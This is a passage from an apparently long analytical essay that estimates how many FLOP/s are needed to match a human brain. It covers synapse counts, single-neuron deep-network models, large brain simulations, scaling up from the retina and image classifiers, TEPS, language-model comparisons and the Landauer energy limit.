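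He also tries the same method on a computer chip. An Nvidia V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. A synapse may well do more useful work than a transistor, so the brain estimate could be off by much less, but counting parts can easily far overestimate the computation required.

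Carlsmith draws on this count and three other methods to judge that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he warns that the more than 30 experts he consulted may lean towards low estimates. His judgement also assumes the right software, which could be very hard to create. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network took about 10^19 FLOPs to train, but takes only about 10^10 to classify a picture.

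### Imitating one neuron with a deep network

The strongest evidence for a much higher C concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, argued that dendrites can't add much computation. Suppose a simple neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one final operation that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are first gathered on ten branches, each with its own 10-FLOP operation, the total rises to only 1,120. Since a neuron can't have more such branches than inputs, the total can't rise more than about elevenfold.

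The argument works if the program processes every input at every step. If it processes only arriving spikes, a neuron with 1,000 inputs may have just one spike to add in a given millisecond. Updating a hundred branches every millisecond would then take about a thousand times as much computation as that addition.

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes an experiment that Beniaguev published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They fed random patterns of spikes into the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron found in the fifth layer of the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict the model's output to the millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network of five to eight layers, which also worked on inputs very different from its training data.

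They then removed one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor, from the cell. This receptor lets current through only when a chemical signal arrives and the voltage nearby is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch can boost each other. Without it, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. So the need for a deep network came mainly from these receptors and how they interact with the shape of the branches.

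Carlsmith calculated how much computation a seven-layer version needs. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time points into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. Repeating this every millisecond takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. If a mind needs that much, the gigawatt data centre from the first section couldn't run one.

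There are good reasons not to treat this total as an estimate of C. Most neurons are very different from a large pyramidal cell, especially the cerebellum's tiny granule cells. Applying the full per-neuron figure only to neurons outside the cerebellum lowers the total to about 3 × 10^20. The researchers were also imitating a model of a neuron, and a real neuron might take more or fewer operations to imitate.

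More importantly, the size of a network that successfully imitates a neuron is only an upper limit on the computation needed. The researchers said a much smaller network might work, and released their data so that others could look for one. *The ELM Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) describes an artificial neuron with a set of slowly fading memory variables. It matched the same cell using fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the deep network had used millions. If it uses each number about once per millisecond, that is roughly 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron and 2 × 10^18 for the brain, a thousandth of the original figure. This is still above Carlsmith's range, so his high estimate may not include enough computation for dendrites.

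Even the smaller imitation may reproduce detail that the brain doesn't use. Both networks were built to match the timing of individual spikes, but in many circuits only the average spike rate may matter. Beniaguev also cites evidence that about 90% of a cortical neuron's excitatory synapses have almost no effect on the voltage at its cell body. A program could perhaps skip most of those when computing the neuron's output, though the brain may keep them in reserve for learning.

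Even if predicting a neuron takes a seven-layer network, the neuron can't necessarily do whatever the network can. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. The researchers proposed testing this directly by trying to teach a single cortical neuron a task within the network's abilities, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano is very sceptical that this would work, but if it did, it would be strong evidence against simple models of the neuron.

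### Smaller brains and the need for memory

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that, for brains the size of a mammal's, the main hardware problems are now memory and the speed of the connections between chips, rather than arithmetic. To give an idea of why, the table applies the two ways of counting synaptic operations to a fly, a mouse and a human. It uses Izhikevich's model for the neurons and one FLOP per synaptic update. It also assumes that each synapse receives one spike per second and takes ten bytes of memory, which matches the 10,000 terabytes that Izhikevich needed for about 10^15 synapses.

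| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s, paying only for spikes | FLOP/s, updating every millisecond | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^10 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 7 × 10^7 | about 10^11 | 10^12 | 10^14 | 1 terabyte |
| Human | 9 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 | 3,000 terabytes |

A simulation of a fly's brain fits easily on one graphics chip, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that single chips can already simulate whole nervous systems of insect size. A good AI chip in 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second and hold roughly 100 gigabytes. Two such chips could do the arithmetic for the less demanding version of a human brain simulation, but storing the synapses would take 30,000. A program could use fewer chips if it compressed the wiring or recomputed it when needed, as Izhikevich did, but this would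 require more arithmetic.

When one brain is spread over thousands of chips, the chips can also spend most of their time waiting for data. Each neuron sends its spikes to thousands of others, many of them on different chips. The program has to deliver every spike and look up the strength of every synapse it reaches, but it does only one addition per synapse.

These figures leave out a good deal of biology. Zanichelli and colleagues touch only briefly on neuromodulation and on how synapses change, and they deliberately omit detailed treatment of gene activity and proteins. They say that most existing brain models ignore neuromodulation. If those processes need several variables per synapse, a simulation will need more memory as well as more arithmetic.

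### Simulations that have actually run

Researchers have been running brain-sized simulations for two decades. In 2005, Izhikevich completed a simulation of 10^11 simple neurons on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second took 50 days, and he estimated that running in real time would take about a million processors at 384 gigahertz each. In 2013, a Japanese and German team used the K computer in Kobe to simulate a network about 2% of the size of a human brain. In a study published in 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai used brain scans to guide a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 550 synapses per neuron.

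In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer. Their model was far more detailed and divided each neuron into many electrical compartments.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | about 10^15 | 27 processors | 50 days |
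| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 10^13 | 82,944 processors | 40 minutes |
| Fudan, 2024 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^13 | 14,012 graphics chips | one to two minutes |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | about 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | Fugaku | 32 seconds |

The K computer run shows that counting arithmetic can greatly underestimate the hardware a simulation needs. A network of that size needs less than 10^14 FLOP/s if we count only the operations triggered by spikes, and the machine was rated at about 10^16. By that count, it should have run the network a hundred times faster than real time, but it ran 2,400 times slower than real time. The model's synapses were more elaborate than a single addition, which explains part of the gap, but moving data probably accounts for most of it.

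The mouse simulation gives a rough estimate of the computing power needed for extra detail. Running the model in real time would take the equivalent of 32 Fugakus, each capable of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 FLOP/s in total. That is more than 10^12 FLOP/s of capacity per neuron, and 10^11 neurons at the same rate would need about 10^23 FLOP/s. Large simulations seldom use more than a small part of a machine's rated speed, so the simulation probably did much less arithmetic than these figures imply. Allowing for that, the result is not far from the roadmap's 10^22 for a model with this kind of electrical detail.

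All these runs measure the computing resources a particular model uses on a particular machine. They don't show that the model can do what a brain does, and none of them produced anything like the behaviour of a person or a mouse. In the K computer's network, the neurons were connected at random. In 2012 the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues built a much smaller model, with 2.5 million simple neurons, that could recognise handwritten digits and continue number sequences. It shows that simple neurons can do some useful mental work, though only a tiny part of what a person can do.

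The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. An ordinary laptop is more than fast enough to run a simple model of these neurons. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce some specific behaviours. The main obstacle is a shortage of data on how the worm's neurons and synapses work, which more FLOP/s won't fix.

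## Checking the count against machines that do similar work

A count of the brain's parts can go badly wrong if the estimator picks the wrong parts or misjudges what they do. Carlsmith also tries a method that works from the top down. It starts with a piece of the brain whose job a machine can already do, takes the machine's operations per second, and scales up to the whole brain:

C = operations per second the machine needs / share of the brain that does the same job

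If a program needs 10^10 operations per second to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, C is 10^13. The method requires that the brain and the machine do the same job, and a way to measure what share of the brain does it, but no theory of how neurons work.

### Scaling up from the retina

Scientists understand the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, better than most of the brain, so it is an obvious place to start. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) compared it with robot vision programs. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals differences in light, over space or time, in one patch of the image. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one such edge or movement, so a million detections take 10^8 instructions, and repeating them ten times a second takes 10^9 instructions per second.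 Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching human behaviour would take 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's figure works out to only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons together without imitating any of them. His figure is therefore an estimate for matching a person's performance, and is little help in estimating how much computing it would take to copy a brain.

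The estimate also depends on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled the same 10^9 by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 for the brain. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold. The size ratio depends on the retina's mass, for which estimates differ. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith also cites an estimate of 0.4 grams from Rahul Sarpeshkar. With the heavier retina, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large and the estimate falls to 4 × 10^12.

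The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to huge changes in brightness, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Carlsmith therefore looks at two artificial networks that predict the spikes of real retinal cells in response to natural scenes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one for salamander cells in 2019. It needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict 2,500 of the retina's output cells, or roughly 10^7 per cell. Batty and colleagues built the other for primate cells in 2017, and Carlsmith estimates it needs about 10^8 per cell. At these rates, a human retina with a million output cells would take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

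The estimate depends heavily on how many cells can share one network, since most of the arithmetic goes into processing the image. In a typical experiment, the salamander network predicts the responses of only 5 to 15 cells, at about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a whole retina would need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith isn't sure how many cells to assume.

Here are the three retina estimates scaled up to a brain in different ways, in operations per second:

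| Scaling by | Brain compared with retina | Moravec (10^9) | Salamander network (10^13) | Primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 times | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
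| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The choice of rule for scaling from the retina to the brain can change the estimate by a factor of a thousand. Sandberg objected to Moravec's use of volume because the two tissues have different structures, and he preferred to count neurons. Scaling by synapses fits best with the bottom-up count, where most operations come from spikes arriving at synapses. But the synapse ratio relies on Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith doesn't know where that figure comes from.

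None of these rules accounts for differences in the kind of work. The retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, while the cortex is full of loops. Both differences could mean that a piece of cortex needs more computation than a piece of retina the same size. Moravec argued that evolution may instead have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina researchers told Carlsmith that scaling up from the retina seemed fairly reasonable.

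The two network estimates probably overstate the computation needed to do the retina's job. The salamander network takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier can use half as much computation to process ten colour pictures a second, each with about twenty times as many pixels, and also label what is in them. Predicting a cell's spikes seems to take much more arithmetic than extracting the information they carry. This is one reason Carlsmith treats the networks as only weak evidence that C is above his range of 10^13 to 10^17.

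### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's example of an image classifier is EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its first five guesses include the right answer about 95% of the time, about the same as a person who took the test. Each picture takes 10^9 FLOPs. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

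The visual cortex has very roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. C would be only 10^11 to 10^12 if the visual cortex did nothing but classify pictures, but it also helps people find their way through a three-dimensional world and fills in gaps in what they see. In mice, some of the neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith therefore has to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into recognising objects, and how much larger the network would have to be to recognise them as well as people do. Classifiers make mistakes that people don't, and they did 40% to 45% worse when researchers tested them on a more varied set of everyday photographs.

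| | Share of capacity spent on classifying | Share of the whole brain | Increase needed for human-level results | C (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of its first area, V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

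In the middle row, a hundredfold increase brings the network to 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.01% to 0.1% gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The hundredfold increase has some basis, because a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs needs about that much more computation. Carlsmith admits he pulled the thousandfold increase "out of thin air".

Some evidence suggests the comparison is meaningful. Classifiers develop detectors for edges and curves much like those in the visual cortex. A model based on one such network explained about half of the explainable variation in how neurons fired in monkeys' V1, the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes. But these findings don't show what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces. That question may not have an answer, and Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

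The choice of task also affects the estimate. A network that locates several objects in a picture, as well as naming them, uses 300 times as much computation as a classifier. Using that network in the middle row would raise C to between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18, unless one also assumed that locating objects takes up more of the brain. However, classifiers waste arithmetic multiplying by zero. The chip maker Cerebras estimates that this accounts for 50% to 98% of multiplications on ordinary hardware. The spike count in the previous section excludes silent inputs, so a fair comparison might divide the classifier's figure by between two and fifty.

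To get a C well above 10^17 from this network, one has to assume that it does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of V1. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, which he takes as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. Similar estimates from hearing and language are lower. Eric Drexler gets about 10^12 FLOP/s by comparison with a speech recogniser and 10^13 by comparison with a translation system, and Ray Kurzweil gets 10^14 from locating sounds. All three depend on similar guesses about what share of the brain does each task, and Carlsmith hasn't checked the estimates.

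### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

Moving data can slow a brain simulation more than arithmetic does, and computer scientists have a benchmark for it called traversed edges per second, or TEPS. It measures how quickly a machine can explore a huge random network of points and links, and following one link counts as one traversed edge. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, so that every spike arriving at a synapse is one traversal:

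TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

For 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the result is between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14, or roughly 10^14.

Carlsmith's count of arriving spikes measures the same thing, so the TEPS figure can't confirm it, because an error in the firing rate would make both wrong. TEPS is useful because engineers have measured it on real machines. Communication also uses a lot of the brain's energy. AI Impacts estimates at least 10%, counting only the costs it could clearly assign to sending signals along nerve fibres, and Sharma cites about 95%.

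The supercomputer Sequoia held the record in 2014 with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. NVIDIA has since announced 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS on a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips. That is 5 × 10^10 per chip, so reaching 10^14 TEPS would take about 2,000 chips. Yet a single H100 can do roughly the 10^15 operations per second that Carlsmith thinks are probably enough. The TEPS comparison is rough, because the brain has five to nine times as many synapses as NVIDIA's test network had links, which would make the brain's task harder. But many of the brain's connections may be short, and a computer can follow local links more easily than random ones.

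Carlsmith also mentions a "communication method", which uses the brain's communication capacity as evidence of how much it computes. He discusses it only briefly and hasn't vetted any estimates. One way to apply it is to assume that a brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as a computer. The NVIDIA cluster can perform about 20,000 operations for every edge it traverses, so a brain at 10^14 TEPS would perform 2 × 10^18 operations per second. Sequoia could perform about 900 per edge, which gives 9 × 10^16. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from the machines. H100 chips have so much arithmetic capacity because their buyers want to multiply large matrices.

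Moravec made a similar argument based on computer memory. Computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each instruction they can carry out per second. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the same ratio gives 10^14 instructions per second, which equals his estimate from the retina. But as he acknowledges, computers have this ratio because people want machines that respond on a human timescale, so the agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

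It also matters which communication one counts. Sandberg notes that some people think the information that really matters is what passes through conscious thought, perhaps 40 bits per second or less. The traffic between neurons is more than a trillion times larger. A brain emulation has to carry all of that traffic, but an artificial mind might need far less.

### Language models as a yardstick

An image classifier does such a narrow job that the estimate depends mostly on how much of the brain one thinks it replaces. Language models can hold conversations, write programs and solve mathematical problems, so they cover much more of what people use their minds for. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues that these models have only recently made it possible to compare people and computers quantitatively on language. It also argues against comparing a chip's wattage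 with a brain's without asking how much work each does.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two FLOPs per parameter, so

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

The rule counts only active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. It leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which can become substantial in very long texts.

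At 100 tokens per second, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 100 = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The table also includes Llama 3 405B, a 2024 Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token, and Mistral Large 4, an open model from October 2026. The slower speed, 3 tokens per second, is roughly how fast a person talks.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 3 tokens per second | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second |
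|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7 billion | 4 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 3 × 10^11 | 10^13 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 2.4 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^13 |

Shiller gives 8 × 10^14 operations per second for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, ten times what the rule gives at 100 tokens per second. His figure would fit a speed of 1,000 tokens per second. For each mind, he adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second, about twelve times what the Llama model needs at 100 tokens per second.

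Nobody knows which speed to use for the comparison with a person. Three tokens per second matches human speech, but people also think without speaking. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and much of it is closer to thinking than to talking. The table's two speeds differ by a factor of about 33, and so do the resulting values of C.

If the speed were settled, a model that did a task with 10^13 FLOP/s would show that this much computation is enough for the task, however the brain does it. This evidence needs no scaling, so it is much firmer than anything from the retina. If one model could do everything a person's mind can do, the computation it used would be a sufficient C for matching human performance. But a model can't be used to measure how much computation is needed for abilities it lacks.

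Some of the missing abilities seem to need little computation. The middle estimate for recognising objects as well as people do was 10^12 FLOP/s, which would add about 1% to the Llama model's total at 100 tokens per second. The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't get better at a job over several months as a new employee would, unless someone stores notes for it or trains it again. Updating the parameters after every token by the standard training method would only double or triple the computation. But if learning on the job requires a method that nobody has found yet, it could take almost any amount of computation.

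One can also treat the Llama model as part of a brain, as Carlsmith does with the classifier. If the model does a tenth of the brain's work, C is 8 × 10^14, and if it does a hundredth, C is 8 × 10^15. Both values are within Carlsmith's range, but the share is again a guess.

Language models may need less computation than a brain because they work in a better way. Sandberg points out that artificial networks can directly perform calculations that a brain could at best approximate, because each neuron has only local information. Evolution also had to build brains out of slow, unreliable cells, fit them inside a skull and grow them from a small genome. In addition, people now use language models for some tasks that brains are poorly suited to, possibly including writing software. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes a computer only one FLOP but takes a brain a great many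 spikes. He thinks vision is a fairer test of the brain's capacity, because evolution had good reason to make it efficient.

Another reason is that most of the learning happens elsewhere. In 1998 Moravec expected large computers at the factory to do the training and then copy the results into many robots with modest processors. Language models work much like this. Meta used about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs to train Llama 3 405B, while a brain running at 10^15 operations per second would perform only about 10^24 in its first thirty years. But spread over a million copies, the training comes to 4 × 10^19 FLOPs each, which is less than a week of running the model at 100 tokens per second. An estimate of N can therefore leave out training if the minds are copies of a few originals, but not if each has to learn from scratch.

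The amount of computation language models use also changes as engineers improve their designs. Mistral Large 4 uses about an eighth as many operations per token as the Llama model from two years earlier. A value of C taken from language models therefore applies only to the software of a particular year. Better software could lower it again, but it could rise if companies find that larger models or longer reasoning are worth paying for.

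None of this gives a C for copying a particular person, because a language model's parameters don't correspond to anyone's synapses. It also doesn't settle C for a mind with human-like experience, if such experience depends on how a brain is organised.

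## The minimum energy of an operation and the ceiling it puts on the brain

The brain's energy use gives another way to set an upper limit on C. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum on the energy a computer must spend each time it discards a bit of information. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the largest number of bits a brain could discard per second, whatever its parts are doing. Carlsmith calls this the limit method. It needs no model of a neuron and no guess about what share of the brain a machine can replace, but converting discarded bits to FLOP/s requires further assumptions.

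### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A box with a partition down the middle and a single gas molecule inside can store one bit. If the molecule is on the left, the bit is 0, and if it is on the right, the bit is 1. To erase the bit, we have to make sure the molecule ends up on the left, without first checking where it is. We can pull out the partition, so that the molecule wanders through the whole box, and then slowly push a piston in from the right to the middle. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. The box stays at the temperature of the room, so all the energy we put in ends up in the room as heat.

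A cleverer machine couldn't avoid this cost, because of entropy. The entropy of a system is k times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements it could be in, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Before the erasure the molecule could be in either half of the box, and afterwards it can only be in one. Halving the number of possible arrangements lowers the entropy by k ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. But the second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the box loses. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and

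heat released per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this principle in 1961. The minimum energy applies to losing information rather than to changing it. Someone who already knows that the box holds a 1 can make it a 0 by turning the box round, which in principle takes no energy. Ordinary arithmetic loses information, because once a computer replaces 58 and 23 with their sum, 81, the two original numbers can't be recovered from the result.

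The minimum energy per bit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, and 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at 310 kelvin, the temperature of a human body. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) puts the energy of one switching event in a modern computer at about 10^-17 joules, more than 3,000 times the room-temperature minimum.

Bérut and colleagues tested the principle in 2012 with a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two neighbouring positions. They moved the bead into one position regardless of where it had started and measured the heat released. The more slowly they moved it, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer confirmed the result more precisely in 2014. Some have disputed how to derive the principle, but the philosopher of physics David Wallace told Carlsmith that most physicists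 accept it.

### What 20 watts can pay for

At 20 watts and a minimum of 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg gets 1.6 × 10^22 because his figure for the minimum energy at body temperature is less than half the correct one. A cold room doesn't raise the limit, because the brain has to shed its heat through the skull and the blood, which stay warm.

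This figure is generous because it assumes that the brain spends all its energy erasing bits. Loose estimates suggest that about 40% goes to tasks such as making proteins and fats, and some of the rest goes to moving signals. Carlsmith ignores these other uses because subtracting them doesn't change the order of magnitude.

If the brain did arithmetic like a digital computer, the limit on FLOP/s would follow directly. An operation that replaces two 8-bit numbers with one 8-bit result erases at least eight bits. Takahashi gives N to N log N bits for an operation with N bits of precision, which is 8 to 24 bits for an 8-bit operation if the logarithm is base 2. Existing circuits erase far more, because they also discard intermediate results. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that even the most efficient digital multiplier they studied erases 8 × N² bits.

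| Operation | Bits erased | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical operation that erases one bit | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit operation that discards only one of its inputs | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit operation at the top of Takahashi's range | 24 | 3 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit multiplication in an efficient digital circuit | 512 | 10^19 |
| 8-bit multiplication in which 3,000 transistors each erase a bit | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

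Even the figure in the last row is 2,000 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. So if C is 10^15, the Landauer limit doesn't stop a conventional computer from running a mind on a brain's power. At 512 erased bits per operation, the minimum would be about 1.5 milliwatts, and a gigawatt could support about 700 billion such minds. Real chips use far more energy than this minimum, and computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle use less.

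### From erased bits to useful operations

However, the brain may not do arithmetic like a digital computer. If it doesn't, a limit on its erasures isn't automatically a limit on the FLOP/s needed to match it. Carlsmith explains why by extending his comparison with bridges. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of an old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to replace it. But if it's steel, we can't use the amount of mortar to work out how many bricks a replacement needs.

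To get a ceiling on C, we also need to assume that the brain's simplest useful operations erase at least one bit each, on average, and that one FLOP is enough to do the work of such an operation. If both are true, matching the brain takes at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The first premise isn't logically necessary. Suppose a computer has to factor the product of two primes. The product has exactly one pair of prime factors, so the answer contains all the information in the question. In principle, the computer doesn't have to erase anything, though it may still need an enormous number of FLOPs. More generally, a programmer can convert any computation into one that keeps enough intermediate results to run backwards, apparently with only modest extra time and memory.

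Two physicists Carlsmith consulted nevertheless expect the brain to erase a lot of bits. In Jess Riedel's example, a rock is flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons reach the eyes, but the brain only has to decide whether to dodge left or right, so it throws out nearly everything else. Jared Kaplan argues that computing systems don't usually do much with a bit before erasing it. Neurons also seem to discard information when they reset their voltage after each spike.

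Christiano is less sure that erasure is the natural way to compute. If evolution had found useful mechanisms that compute without erasure, brains might have depended on them from the start. Engineers find such mechanisms extremely hard to build, but that is weak evidence about what evolution could do. By one calculation, the machinery cells use to build proteins operates within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit.

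The biology of neurons gives better evidence. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT as heat, tens of billions of times the minimum for erasing one bit. One molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 25 kT, enough for 36 erasures. Christiano is very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. Since the brain's 20 watts can supply at most 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, that would put the ceiling at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

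Carlsmith finds these arguments about hardware more convincing than the arguments about algorithms, but notes that they hardly use Landauer's principle. They show that the brain's known parts are wasteful, and anyone who accepts that could set a ceiling well below 7 × 10^21. Their weakness is that the brain might also use a more efficient process that nobody has found.

### Physics that is cheap to undergo and costly to simulate

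The second premise fails for physical processes in general. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating every molecule in a brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s, yet a real brain, with all its molecular activity, runs on 20 watts. The simulation would need about 10^21 FLOPs for every bit the brain could erase with that power. The ceiling can hold only if the brain's performance doesn't depend on most of that molecular detail.

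A brain could exceed the ceiling if some complicated process in it ran almost without loss and the brain then used the result. Quantum computers are meant to work this way. Their steps discard no information until someone reads the answer, and an ordinary computer can need a huge amount of arithmetic to simulate them. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel finds it very reasonable to infer a ceiling of about 10^22 FLOP/s, but only if the brain's computation is essentially digital or analogue.

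The brain seems unlikely to use anything more exotic. Kaplan thinks it unlikely that something so large and warm computes without dissipating energy. Many of the brain's signals also travel by diffusion, which increases entropy, and neurons release heat in making their signals strong enough to stand out from random noise. A program also needn't compute details that noise wipes out before they affect anything, which further supports the ceiling.

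A less exotic possibility is that the brain uses analogue computing. Sarpeshkar notes that an analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with four to eight transistors, compared with about 3,000 in a digital circuit, because the physics of the transistors does the arithmetic. A brain that used similar methods could do far more on 20 watts than a digital machine. The lowest rows of the table assume the inefficiency of digital circuits, so they may be too low to serve as ceilings. The figure of 7 × 10^21 still holds as long as each analogue operation releases at least kT ln 2 and one FLOP can replace it.

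Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that the calculation gives a very reasonable loose upper bound. The physicist David Wolpert expects it to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery just to send one bit along its output fibre (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). He thinks that anyone who believes matching the brain takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s should at least answer the argument. Carlsmith defers partly to these experts, and thinks it very unlikely that matching human performance takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

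This would rule out the highest published values of C, but only as estimates of the computation needed to match the brain's performance. If copying a particular person requires a model of the chemistry in every neuron, the program might need the roadmap's 10^25 FLOP/s even though the brain erases no more than 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The limit also does little to narrow the range of estimates for the number of minds. At Sharma's efficiency of 10^12 operations per joule, a mind at the ceiling would draw seven gigawatts, so a gigawatt data centre couldn't run even one mind at any of the excluded values.

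### How the brain spends its energy

A brain spends much of its energy keeping cells ready to signal. Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons use 28% of the energy to maintain their resting voltages, and that glia use another 10% to maintain theirs. According to Sandberg's summary, spikes account for about 13%, and releasing and recycling the chemicals at synapses for about 1%.

In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated how many operations the brain performs from the energy its signals actually use, instead of the theoretical minimum. A spike travels along an insulated nerve fibre by jumping between gaps in the insulation, and each jump takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. With 10 watts available, the brain could make 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Merkle thought this was roughly equal to the number of synaptic operations, though equating the two takes a guess. This rate is more than a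 million times below the Landauer ceiling and close to Carlsmith's middle estimate of C.

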